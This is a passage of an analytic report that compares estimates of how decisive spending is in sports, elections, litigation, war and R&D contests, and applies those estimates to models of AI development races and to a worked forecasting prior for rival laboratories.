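In the Navy contests, the benefit of extra attempts is much larger. The *Supplement to "An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests"* (Bhattacharya, 2021) compares a contest with one company to one that admits up to four companies to both phases. The additional attempts in Phase II add about 309% of the original social surplus, which is the value of the product minus research and delivery costs. The companies' lower effort in Phase II subtracts only about 13%, because a rival will probably fail and so gives a company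 little reason to change its plans.

### Coding and prediction contests

Online competitions record every entry and its score, so they avoid some of the difficulties with patents and government contracts. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations offer prizes for the most accurate predictions from a data set. The average competition attracted 894 teams, lasted 82 days and offered about $30,000.

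Teams with scores in the top quarter made 40 submissions on average, compared with 16.5 for all teams, so the other three quarters must have averaged about nine. These averages aren't enough to estimate r, because they don't show how submissions varied within each group and because reaching the top quarter is much easier than winning.

Submissions are also partly a result of success. A team that is doing well has more reason to continue, and a public leaderboard shows teams how they are doing. Lemus and Marshall estimated that a leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21%, mainly because the most able players submitted more, and that it raised the best score by 1.7%.

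They then gave a leaderboard to a random half of 44 student competitions, which increased both submissions and the best score. This confirms that information affects effort, but every team in a competition had access to the leaderboard, so the experiment does not show how much a team gains by submitting more than its rivals. An experiment to estimate r would need to randomly assign different submission limits to teams in the same competition.

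In their model, each submission receives a random score from a distribution that depends on the player's ability. If all players were equally able, the model would again imply an exponent r of 1, this time for the number of submissions. Differences in ability would act roughly as advantage weights.

Even with r = 1, extra effort raises the chance of winning only slightly when there are hundreds of rivals. The average competition received about 14,750 submissions. If all teams were equally able, a team that doubled its submissions from 40 to 80 would raise its chance of winning from about 0.27% to about 0.54%.

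The exponent for working time is probably lower than the exponent for submissions. The average time between a team's submissions grew as the competitions went on, perhaps because improvements became harder to find. If doubling its working time allowed a team to make only 50% more submissions, an exponent of 1 for submissions would correspond to an exponent of 0.58 for working time. But teams that learn from earlier attempts may produce better submissions later, which would raise the exponent for working time.

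Luck also affects the final ranking. Kaggle tests each submission on two sets of hidden data. The score on one set appears on the public leaderboard, and the score on the other decides the prizes and stays secret until the end. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99, yet in about 21% of competitions the winner was not among the top three on the final public leaderboard. When the best teams have nearly equal scores, very small random differences can change the winner.

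The rules of a contest also affect effort. Kireyev (2020), in *Prize Allocation and Entry in Ideation Contests*, simulated changes to contests for ideas. Limiting submissions attracted more entrants but lowered the expected quality of the best idea. A larger prize improved that quality but did not necessarily attract many more people. Offering several prizes discouraged stronger participants and encouraged weaker ones. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, propose prizes that depend on what happens during a contest, not only on the final ranking. An analyst who pools contests with different prizes could therefore mistake the effect of a rule for the effect of effort.

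People also adjust their effort to the strength of their opponents. According to Innovation Growth Lab, a study of coding contests by Kevin Boudreau, Karim Lakhani and Michael Menietti found that additional competitors had almost no effect on the least skilled contestants. The effect became more negative as skill increased, then more positive among the very best. Strong contestants who aren't quite the best may have the most to lose, since another rival can turn a realistic chance of a prize into a poor one.

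*Motives, Gender, and Experience* tested for a similar effect among 1,677 coders in 38 Topcoder matches. Topcoder sorts coders into divisions by skill rating, so a coder just above the dividing line is barely better than one just below it but faces much stronger opponents. Comparing the two shows how stronger opponents affect performance. The results support the theory that people perform worse against much stronger opponents. As with the underdogs in tennis, this drop in performance makes effort look more decisive than it is.

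### What rivals learn and what losers keep

In most research contests, a company that makes early progress tries to keep it secret. Bhattacharya simulated a version of the Navy programme in which companies had to share their Phase I breakthroughs. The Navy would choose the most valuable plan and give it to every company that entered Phase II, including those whose own ideas had failed. Microeconomic Insights reports that this would increase total surplus by 47%.

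Sharing would also weaken the effect of spending on who wins, because a company that succeeded in Phase I would no longer start Phase II with a better plan than its rivals. Extra Phase I spending would still make it more likely that someone found a good idea, but would do much less to help the company that paid for it. The exponent for overall progress can therefore be high while the exponent for winning is low.

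Losing companies may benefit from their own research too. In the Navy programme they keep the rights to their technical data and can use the data elsewhere. Bhattacharya cites a survey of Defense Department projects in which 10% of Phase II awards led to revenue of at least $5 million, counting any Phase III contract. About a quarter led to between $1 million and $5 million, and almost two thirds led to little or nothing. He estimates that benefits outside the contests could be worth up to half of the surplus the programme generates.

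The evidence on whether taking part helps companies win other contracts is mixed. Bhattacharya (2020) found limited signs that it improved their prospects elsewhere or led to takeovers. *Opening Up Military Innovation* found that conventional awards from the programme made companies more likely to win another award from it later, but did not increase their other defence contracts, venture capital funding or patents. A company might therefore value an award mainly because it improves the chance of winning another from the same programme.

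A payoff for losing affects any structural estimate of r. What matters to a company is the difference between winning and losing, so for two equally placed rivals the formula becomes

r = 4x / (V − L)

where x is each company's spending, V is what the winner receives and L is what the loser receives. In the $8 million licence example, spending of $1.2 million each implied r = 0.6. If the loser can sell its research for $4 million, the same spending implies r = 1.2. An analyst who overlooks the loser's payoff will conclude that research money is less decisive than it really is.

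Famous technology races rarely provide enough information to correct for these problems. The two contests Fonseca mentions, between VHS and Betamax video recorders and between Blu-ray and HD DVD, each produced one winner, and a single result is compatible with almost any value of r. Customers and film studios also had reason to join the side they expected to win, so a small early lead could grow without any further difference in spending.

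A vaccine race could offer more data, because each candidate either works or fails. But governments and investors have good reason to give the most money to candidates that already look promising, just as the Navy does. A reliable estimate would need many comparable projects and a factor that affected their success only through their funding.

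## How the estimates compare across the five domains

The estimates of r for a single contest run from about 0.1 to 3.4, but they measure different inputs, and the studies vary widely in quality. The table puts them on one scale, which makes sense only if the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' inputs. Tests by Peeters and Hwang suggest that they do in American sports and European battles, but comparable tests for elections, litigation and R&D seem to be lacking.

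Gonzalez-Eiras, Harmon and Rossi (2020) revised their payroll exponent for the NFL in *Fundamentals and Institutional Choice in US Sports Leagues*, and the table uses the new figure. Brackets contain 95% ranges unless labelled otherwise. The last column gives the chance that a contestant with twice its rival's input wins, if the two are otherwise equal and draws are excluded. For elections, σ is the standard deviation of the vote around its expected value, in percentage points.

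| Contest | Input | Outcome and length | Kind and method | r | Chance with double the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sports** | | | | | |
| NBA | Payroll | Win, one game | Direct, logistic regression | 1.54 (0.83 to 2.25) | 74% |
| NBA | Salaries on court | Win, one game | Direct, with team weights | 1.27 (1.21 to 1.33, probably too narrow) | 71% |
| NFL | Payroll | Win, one game | Direct, logistic regression | 0.98 (0.07 to 1.89) | 66% |
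| NHL | Payroll | Win, one game | Direct, logistic regression | 0.74 (0.35 to 1.13) | 63% |
| MLB | Payroll | Win, one game | Direct, logistic regression | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 53% |
| European football, seven leagues | Market value of line-up | Win or loss, one match | Direct, maximum likelihood | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81, probably too narrow) | 63% |
| MLB | Runs | Share of games won, one season | Direct, regression on log-odds | 1.86 (1.78 to 1.94) | 78% |
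| MLB | Payroll | Win a 162-game series | Converted from one game | 0.75 for random teams, 1.7 for otherwise equal ones | 63% or 76% |
| NBA | Payroll | Win an 82-game series | Converted from one game | About 11 for otherwise equal teams | Over 99.9% |
| **Elections** | | | | | |
| House, open seats | Campaign spending | Win the seat, one campaign | Converted from vote share | 1.3 (0.49 if σ is 13) | 71% |
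| House, money equally effective | Campaign spending | Win the seat, one campaign | Converted from vote share | 0.53 (0.20 if σ is 13) | 59% |
| House, rematches | Campaign spending | Win the seat, one campaign | Converted, rough comparison | About 0.13 | 52% |
| House, incumbent against challenger | Campaign spending | Win the seat, one campaign | Converted from a flexible success function | 0.37 (1.1 at larger spending leads) | 56% |
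| Senate | Campaign spending | Win the seat, one campaign | Converted from vote share | 1.9 (0.7 to 2.9, depending on assumptions) | 79% |
| **Litigation** | | | | | |
| New Jersey pay disputes | Legal fees | Arbitrator's choice, one case | Converted from win rates and typical fees | 0.15 (−0.35 to 0.64) | 53% |
| **War** | | | | | |
| Early modern Europe | Troop numbers | Win, one battle | Direct, logistic regression | 0.70 (0.47 to 0.94) | 62% |
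| Battles, 1600–1973 | Force ratio | Attacker's success, one battle | Converted from a probit regression | 0.45 to 0.53 | 58% to 59% |
| Second World War | Combat power score | Win, one engagement | Direct, logistic regression | 3.42 (2.09 to 4.75) | 91% |
| International disputes | Military spending | Win, draw or loss, one dispute | Converted from commodity windfalls | 0.35 (1.4 without draws) | 56% |
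| **R&D** | | | | | |
| Navy contracts | Phase II effort | Project succeeds, about two years | Converted from a structural model | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.35) | 53% |
| Navy contracts | Phase II funding | Phase III contract, about two years | Converted from a regression | 1.7 | 76% |

Four things could explain why the estimates differ: whether the input is money or performance, how many rounds the contest has, how well the study measured the effect, and how much luck the contest involves.

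### Money or performance

Baseball gives the clearest evidence that the choice of input matters. In the same league and overlapping seasons, r is 1.86 for runs and 0.16 for payroll, because extra payroll buys few extra runs. Random errors in the payroll figures are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would have to make up about 91% of the variation in recorded payroll ratios to shrink an exponent of 1.86 to 0.16.

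Hwang's two exponents come from sets of battles that differ in the input, the period and how Dupuy built his scores, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the input. Hwang's function correctly identifies the winner in 84% of the Second World War engagements and 68% of the earlier battles, but any of these differences could explain that gap.

The change of input seems a better explanation for the 3.42 than a change in warfare. Rotte and Schmidt's force-ratio estimate, which covers battles up to 1973, gives weak support for this. Their r is about 0.5, but if superior numbers had become five times as decisive by the 1940s, a sample that includes the twentieth century should give a figure above 0.70. The support is weak because their regression also controls for leadership and morale, which may absorb some of the effect of numbers.

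The choice of pay measure seems to matter much less. The NBA exponents for total payroll and for the salaries of players on court are similar, although the data come from different decades.

### The number of rounds

No pair of fitted estimates differs only in the number of rounds, so the evidence that the number of rounds affects the exponent comes from a calculation. If games are independent, baseball's payroll exponent rises from 0.16 for one game to 1.7 for a 162-game series between otherwise equal teams. With the revised NFL figure, the same calculation gives about 3.1 for a 16-game series.

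Extra rounds help the stronger side only if the luck in each round is independent of the luck in the others. An election resembles a contest with one round per voter. If 300,000 voters made up their minds independently, the square-root rule from sports would make the exponent for winning the seat about 440 times the exponent for vote share. With a σ of 5 points, it is only about eight times as high, because the same news and national mood affect many voters at once. Lasting differences between baseball teams have a similar but milder effect.

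The war estimates can't be used to test this explanation. Disputes can last much longer than battles, yet the exponent is 0.35 for disputes and 0.70 for troop numbers in battles. But the dispute estimate uses money as the input and includes draws and concessions, and few of the disputes involved serious fighting.

### The quality of measurement

The NFL estimates come close to isolating the effect of better measurement. Starting quarterbacks take a large share of a team's payroll and often get injured, so Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues subtracted the starter's salary from payroll for the games he missed. Their estimate is now 0.98, compared with 0.66 in the 2017 version, and they report that the effect of payroll is never statistically significant without the correction.

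But they also cite the stronger result as support for the correction, which is partly circular. The corrected estimate may be too high for payroll in general, because losing a quarterback probably hurts a team more than losing other players with the same total salary.

How a study deals with simultaneity can matter much more. For the same phase of the same contracts in the Navy programme, the structural model gives 0.19 and a simple regression gives 1.7. For House elections, the estimates range from 0.13 for rematches to 1.3 for open seats. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two kinds of race, but much of it probably comes from the methods.

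Both gaps are about as large as the gap between the estimates for basketball and baseball. Comparing a regression estimate from one domain with a structural estimate from another could therefore produce a spurious tenfold difference or hide a real one.

### Real differences in luck

The best evidence that some contests involve more luck than others comes from comparing the NBA with MLB. Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.54 for the NBA and 0.16 for MLB. They used the same salary survey, the same regression and nearly the same seasons for both leagues, and each exponent describes a single game. If the true exponents were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

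Part of the gap between the NBA and MLB estimates may arise because payroll tracks talent differently in the two leagues. But if talent were equally decisive in both sports, a 10% payroll lead in the NBA would have to buy as large a talent lead as a 150% payroll lead in MLB. The NBA's limits on pay could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

The data also cover different ranges of payroll ratios, up to 8.7 to 1 in MLB and 2.8 to 1 in the NBA. If extra money becomes less useful at very large leads, the baseball estimate will be lower even if spending has the same effect in both sports at modest leads. Re-estimating r for baseball using only games with a payroll ratio below 2.8 would test this.

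The role of luck in a game also depends on how many rounds the game contains. A basketball team scores dozens of times in a game, while a baseball team averages about 4.5 runs, so luck evens out less in baseball. By the square-root rule, payroll is about as decisive in one NBA game as in a series of 140 baseball games.

European football shows the risk of reading too much into smaller gaps. The exponent is 1.06 in England and 0.61 in France, although the rules are the same, and Yildizparlak had no explanation for the differences between leagues. The standard error for England is about 0.08 if every match is independent. Allowing for lasting differences between teams tripled the standard error in the NBA. If it did the same here, and France's estimate were about as precise as England's, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. A gap of this size between two domains is therefore weak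 evidence that luck matters more in one than in the other.

### Is there a typical exponent?

In 15 of the table's 21 rows, the input is money or the market value of players and the contest has a single round. The main estimate is below 1.5 in 12 of these rows and below 1 in 10. The three estimates above 1.5 are for NBA payroll (1.54), Senate campaigns (1.9) and the Navy regression (1.7).

None of the exceptions is strong evidence of an exponent above 1.5. The NBA estimate is almost as compatible with a true value below 1.5 as with one above it. The Navy estimate is probably too high because of simultaneity, and the Senate estimate could be as low as 0.7 under other assumptions. The 1.5 cut-off is only a convenient way to describe the results, since nothing special happens at that value.

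The other values above 1.5 all involve performance, a composite score or many rounds. But these features don't guarantee a high exponent, since a baseball series between random teams has an exponent of 0.75.

The table's 15 rows cover only ten contests, so counting every row equally would give some contests too much weight. The median across the ten contests is 0.5 using the lowest figure for each and 1.1 using the highest. A contestant with twice its rival's money wins 59% of the time at 0.5 and 69% at 1.1. That range is a reasonable center for the available evidence, but half of the ten contests are sports, and individual estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

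High exponents on money may also be hard to observe. When the exponent r is above 2, one of two equal rivals may prefer to stay out. Sports leagues may cap payrolls where money would otherwise decide too many games. Contests with usable data, which have two funded rivals and varied spending, may therefore have lower exponents than contests in general.

### Gaps in the evidence

A search found no published study that compares exponents across these five domains. The survey by Jia and colleagues discusses data from sports, war and laboratory experiments but does not compare the exponents. The closest work, by Szymanski and by Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues, compares sports with each other.

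Outside sports, the estimates for most domains come from one or two data sets. The only litigation figure is a rough conversion from typical legal fees. Elections have much better records, but most of the election figures in the table come from studies of vote share.

Very unequal contests are also rare in the data. No NHL team in the sample had quite twice its opponent's payroll, and the largest ratio in the NFL was 2.05. For these leagues, the estimated chances of winning with double the payroll are therefore close to extrapolations. The data can't show whether the same exponents hold when one side spends five or ten times as much as the other.

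Researchers may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect of spending. The four payroll exponents and Hwang's two battle exponents are all more than two standard errors above zero, and the larger ones tend to have larger standard errors. Selective publication could produce that pattern, because an estimate from a small or noisy study is statistically significant only if it is large.

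Salary caps could also produce it. If leagues cap spending where money matters most, payrolls there will be similar and the estimates imprecise. The 2017 version of the payroll study did report an NFL result compatible with zero. In elections and legal aid, where many people expect money to matter a lot, a finding of little or no effect is newsworthy. Levitt's rematch study and the Massachusetts housing court trial were both published, so any publication bias may be worse in some domains than in others.

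### Is r = 1 a reasonable default?

Many contest models set r to 1, partly for mathematical convenience. Some theories do imply a value of exactly 1, including one that Jia and colleagues credit to Hirshleifer and John Riley, in which luck multiplies effort and follows an exponential distribution. But these theories only give conditions under which r would equal 1. Laboratory contests can't establish whether it does in real contests, because the experimenter usually chooses the exponent.

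The estimates offer limited support for an exponent of 1. The 95% ranges for payroll in the NBA, NFL and NHL all include 1, as does a rough range for English football. The ranges for baseball payroll, troop numbers in early modern battles and legal fees in New Jersey all lie below 1. No single exponent fits every domain, but 1 is within a factor of two of every direct single-game estimate in the table for the effect of money, except baseball's. An exponent of 1 is a defensible placeholder when nothing is known about a contest, though the converted estimates suggest it may be too high outside sports.

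If the true exponent is 0.5, assuming it is 1 hardly changes the predicted chance of winning with a 10% spending lead, but it greatly understates the lead needed for a 90% chance of winning.

Fixing r at the wrong value can also distort estimates of how well each side uses its money. Suppose r is really 0.5 and one company always spends four times as much as its rival. The company wins two thirds of the time, but an analyst who assumes r = 1 would expect it to win 80% of the time. To match the record, the analyst would have to give the company an advantage weight of one half, and would wrongly conclude that it uses its money half as well as its rival.

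## What these domains imply for AI development races

Researchers have modelled AI development races for more than a decade, and each model needs a rule for who wins. A search found no model that bases this rule on data from real contests. The assumed rules range from a modest advantage for the team that does more research to certain victory for the strongest team, and the choice of rule can change a model's conclusions.

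### What AI race models assume

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and let it choose its safety precautions on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions. They made the most extreme assumption about how the score decides the race, which is that the team with the highest score always builds its AI first, so r is infinite with respect to the score.

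If the team with the highest score is certain to win, teams have a strong reason to cut corners. Suppose the maximum capability is 1, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified and cite no data for its rule that the team with the highest score always wins. The model does not include money. If spending only loosely determined capability, the richest team could often lose even under this rule.

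*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also leaves out spending. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge in steps, and both have the same chance of advancing in each period, so the model can't represent one state outspending the other. The state that uses the more capable version of the technology gets the first chance to win. The model explains when a state that is behind will take risks to catch up.

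In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide the benefits of the AI market in proportion to how fast they develop. A team that works twice as fast as its only rival gets two thirds. That is an exponent of 1, but it is an assumption of the model and relates development speed to market share.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used Hirshleifer's difference form, in which a parameter m sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's odds of winning. Performance is again capability minus safety. As m grows without bound, the model approaches the rule used by Armstrong and colleagues, under which the best performer is certain to win.

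Emery-Xu and colleagues say m is hard to quantify and argue from history instead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given effort would achieve. By 1942, American scientists could forecast the remaining work accurately, which suggests m had risen. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect a high m when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one.

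The value of m matters for policy because, in one set of their simulations, letting rivals see each other's capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Capability in those simulations is spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, so for a state of average capability (0.72) that keeps its safety level fixed, m = 6 converts to an r of about 4.3 (6 × 0.72). No single-contest estimate from the five domains is that high, but this r is the exponent on capability, and the exponent on money could be much lower.

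*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology advances at the same speed until they stop. The risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. In the leading example, a parameter γ sets how strongly a firm's share of a prize depends on its technological lead. The paper varies γ for illustration. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, the race can go no further than about 1.0 unit of technology when γ is 0, 3.5 units when it is 1, and 4.7 units when it is 2.

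In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI with abilities as broad as a human's, divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete in this model, more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed, because speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats the race as a preemption game, in which the main decision is when to act rather than how much to spend.

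### A sensitivity fitted to an assumption

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to quantifying the decisiveness of an AI race. In the paper, three laboratories compete during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving one month before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 1.08, and arriving one year before multiplies them by about 2.5.

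The method resembles a structural estimate because Gan works backwards from how much effort the laboratories choose to make. But Gan assumes both that effort, with racing laboratories using 50% of their computing power for capability research, and the value of the prize. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the estimated sensitivity would double, and a one-year lead would multiply the odds by about six.

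Gan's assumptions also imply an exponent on research computing power. A laboratory with twice its rival's research computing power would finish the takeoff period in about 14.4 months instead of 18. This 3.6-month lead gives odds of about 1.3 to 1, so r is roughly 0.4. This estimate only restates the model's assumptions on the same scale as the other estimates, and it is not evidence about real laboratories.

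The model's results depend heavily on how decisive the contest is. If it is half as decisive, the laboratories use 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 29 months, and the model's probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it is twice as decisive, they use 95% of it for research, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81%.

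### Defining the contest

The right exponent depends on what counts as winning. If one laboratory spends twice as much on research as an equally able rival, its chance of having the best model this quarter may be only slightly better than even, because release timing could decide the result. Holding a lead for several years depends on several generations of models, so some of that luck evens out, but the rival has time to copy. In a race to reach a decisive capability first, catching up later may not help at all.

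The winner of the space race depends on how the race is defined, and a data set that included the first satellite and the first Moon landing would record one victory for each side. As Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA, and it later landed the first people on the Moon.

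The laboratory that arrives first may also fail to win the commercial prize. In Gan's calibration, a laboratory that arrives a year before two equal rivals wins only 55% of the time, because customers can switch to a later model. The exponent for arriving first would therefore be higher than the exponent for commercial leadership.

Even at a given moment, which model is best depends on the test. Suppose two laboratories' models nearly tie on an index of many benchmarks, but one does much better on practical tasks that experts grade by hand. An analyst could record that contest as a draw or a clear win, depending on which test they used.

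The input is just as hard to measure. A search found no comparable figures for how much the leading laboratories spend on research or how much computing power they use for it. Total computing power is a poor substitute because laboratories also use it to serve customers. If two laboratories have the same total, but one uses 50% for research and the other 25%, the ratio of their research inputs is 2 to 1.

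Without that ratio, an analyst can't use a near tie between two models to estimate the exponent r. If both laboratories spent the same amount on research, a near tie is compatible with any value of r. Even with good spending data, a gap in index points would not show how often the higher spender wins, because that also depends on how much luck affects the scores.

### Imitation

Companies can train an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated use of leading American models' outputs to train Chinese rivals. According to Reuters, this could weaken the effect of American limits on chip sales, because Chinese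 developers can build on their rivals' capabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have also built products on openly available Chinese models.

Imitation, like research spillovers, lowers the exponent for winning. It probably lowers it more when winning means holding a lasting lead than when it means reaching a decisive capability first, because a follower that can only copy released models may stay close behind for years without ever getting there first. But secret programmes can also leak. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

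Gan analyzes the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same frontier and have the same chance of winning, however much research each one does. The exponent for winning is therefore zero, although every laboratory's research still speeds up progress for all of them. If laboratories delay publication, each has a head start on its own findings during the delay, so its research again has some effect on its chance of winning.

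### Scoring the five domains

The table scores how closely contests in each domain resemble a race between a few laboratories to reach a decisive capability first. A score of 2 means a close match, 1 a partial match, and 0 little or no match. The scores are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Feature of an AI race | R&D | War | Sports | Elections | Litigation |
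|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input is research money or computing power | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The contest has several linked rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Followers can copy leaders | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Past work accumulates | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| There are a few rivals, but more than two | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second place pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **4** | **2** | **1** |

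The first row gives one point when the input is money spent on something other than research. War gets the point because the result of the commodity windfall study can be converted to an exponent on military spending, although the battle studies use troop numbers or combat power.

The number of AI rivals depends on whom the analyst counts. Gan uses three laboratories, but five American AI developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) were among the signers of a White House safety accord in September 2026, and China has others. The Navy's research contests usually start with two or three companies, which is close enough for a score of 2. Most games, House races and lawsuits have two sides that matter.

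Losers of an AI race would probably still get a fair amount of value. In Gan's baseline, each loser gets a quarter as much value as the winner. Sports leagues share revenue, and a defeated country usually keeps something, but a losing candidate gets no part of the seat. R&D scores only 1 because losers keep their knowledge but may get no patent or contract.

These scores would be different for another contest. For example, sports would score higher as a guide to who has the best model this quarter, because public benchmarks test the same rivals repeatedly under fixed rules.

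### R&D as the closest match

R&D is the only domain where rivals spend money to make progress on a technical problem, as AI laboratories do. Companies build up knowledge from project to project, learn from each other and face the risk that an approach will not work. The model of random discoveries also links research spending directly to the chance of winning.

The Navy data are weak evidence, since the estimates range from 0.19 to 1.7. The Navy's development contracts also averaged about $800,000, while AI laboratories spend billions. A small company's result can depend on one engineer's idea, but a large laboratory runs many experiments at once, so some of the luck averages out and its exponent could be higher.

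The Navy estimates may also be too low for AI because most of the projects failed, whereas a laboratory improving a system it already understands faces less risk of total failure. If progress comes mainly from larger versions of known systems, the argument by Emery-Xu and colleagues about improved technologies supports a higher exponent. If the decisive capability requires a new idea, the low estimates are more relevant.

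### The cases for war and sports

Military competition resembles an AI race in ways that the Navy's contracts do not. No outside authority limits what each side spends, weapons accumulate over years, and governments take a direct interest in the result. The estimated decisiveness of money in international disputes ranges from 0.35 to 1.4, depending on how the analyst treats draws, and the estimates for troop numbers fall within that range.

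One objection to applying estimates from war to AI races is that armies win by destroying each other's forces, whereas an AI laboratory's success doesn't destroy its rival's computers or researchers. A leading laboratory therefore lacks one of the main ways a stronger army extends its advantage. The exponent of 3.42 for combat power is also a poor guide because Dupuy's scores may partly reflect who won.

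Secrecy is another problem that would also affect AI races. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. An analyst who relied on the Air Force's estimate would have thought the wrong country was ahead. Errors of that size would make any forecast from relative spending unreliable, even with the correct value of r.

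Sports have by far the best data, and they partly resemble AI development because teams bid against each other for a few exceptional people, as laboratories do for leading researchers. The same method gives payroll exponents from 0.16 to 1.54, so the effect of money can vary widely.

However, every game starts at nil–nil, while an AI laboratory starts each new model with everything it learned from the last one. Salary caps and drafts also keep payrolls or results close, and a team can't copy a rival's star player. Some of these differences would make payroll exponents too high for AI and others too low, so the overall bias isn't clear.

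Elections and litigation provide less evidence about r, but they show that a large advantage weight can matter more than spending. A laboratory with far better researchers or an established customer base might resemble an incumbent politician, who usually wins whether or not they outspend the challenger.

### Three rivals spending 3:2:1

Suppose three equally capable laboratories spend $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion on research. The table shows how their chances of winning change with r.

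| r | Spends $30 billion | Spends $20 billion | Spends $10 billion | Chance that either smaller rival wins | Their chance if they merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 62% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 22% | 3% | 25% | 50% |

At r = 0.3 the largest spender is the favourite but will probably lose. At r = 3 the smallest has almost no chance.

The last two columns matter for anyone considering a joint project. If the two smaller laboratories merged, they would match the leader's budget and have a 50% chance of winning at every value of r. That would double their combined chance at r = 3 but lower it from 62% at r = 0.3, because two separate attempts give them more chances to get lucky. This assumes that they gain nothing else from combining their staff and knowledge.

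By contrast, a new entrant lowers the leader's chance of winning less when r is higher. If a fourth laboratory also spends $10 billion, the leader's chance falls from 38% to 30% at r = 0.3, from 50% to 43% at r = 1, and from 75% to 73% at r = 3.

An advantage weight can change which laboratory is most likely to win. If the smallest laboratory has a weight of 3, perhaps because of an important discovery, its chance of winning rises to 53% at r = 0.3, making it the clear favourite. At r = 1 it ties with the largest spender at 37.5%, and at r = 3 its chance is still only 8%.

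### Forming a weighted prior

A forecaster who doesn't know r can assign probabilities to several possible values before seeing any results from the contest. This set of probabilities is called a prior. The example below is for a race of about two years to reach a stated capability first, with research spending as the input.

1. Divide each domain's score by the total of 23 and round to the nearest 5%. This gives R&D a weight of 45%, war 25%, sports 15%, elections 10% and litigation 5%.
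2. For each domain, judge how likely each value of r would be if the AI race resembled contests in that domain.
3. Multiply each probability by the domain's weight and add the results across the row.

| r | R&D (45%) | War (25%) | Sports (15%) | Elections (10%) | Litigation (5%) | Weighted prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 15% | 15% | 25% | 40% | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 20% | 35% | 30% | 31.5% |
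| 1 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 27.75% |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.25% |

Each of the five values stands for a range, so 0.5 covers about 0.3 to 0.7. The probabilities in the domain columns are judgments based on the estimates for money and similar inputs. Poor evidence makes a domain's probabilities more spread out but does not reduce its weight, which depends only on how closely the domain resembles AI development races. The R&D probabilities are spread out because the R&D estimates differ widely. The R&D column also has the highest probability at r = 4, since luck may matter less for a large laboratory than for a small contractor.

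Calculating each laboratory's chance of winning at every value of r, then averaging those chances using the prior, gives 49% for the largest spender, 32% for the middle one and 19% for the smallest. Averaging r first, which gives 1.04, would understate the smallest laboratory's chance at 16%, because it ignores how well a small rival does if r is low.

Giving all five domains equal weight changes the forecast only slightly, to 48%, 32% and 20%, because their columns overlap so much. Someone who disagrees with the forecast should therefore look first at the columns, particularly the probability of high exponents.

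The prior needs adjusting if the contest has a different length or involves more copying. If a lasting lead means winning two of the next three generations of models, and luck is independent each time, the exponent is about 1.5 times the exponent for one generation. If followers also gain half as much from the leader's research as from their own, the exponent halves to about 0.75 times its value for one generation without copying. A longer race is therefore not necessarily more decisive when followers can copy the leader.

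### Updating the prior

When a contest ends, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each r by the probability of the actual result under that r, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. Suppose the smallest laboratory wins the 3:2:1 race. Its chance of winning was 29% if r = 0.2 but only 1% if r = 4, so the result is strong evidence against high exponents.

| r | Prior | After the smallest spender wins | After the largest spender wins |
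|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.5% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 40% | 27% |
| 1 | 27.75% | 24% | 28% |
| 2 | 14% | 5% | 18% |
| 4 | 7.25% | 0.4% | 12% |

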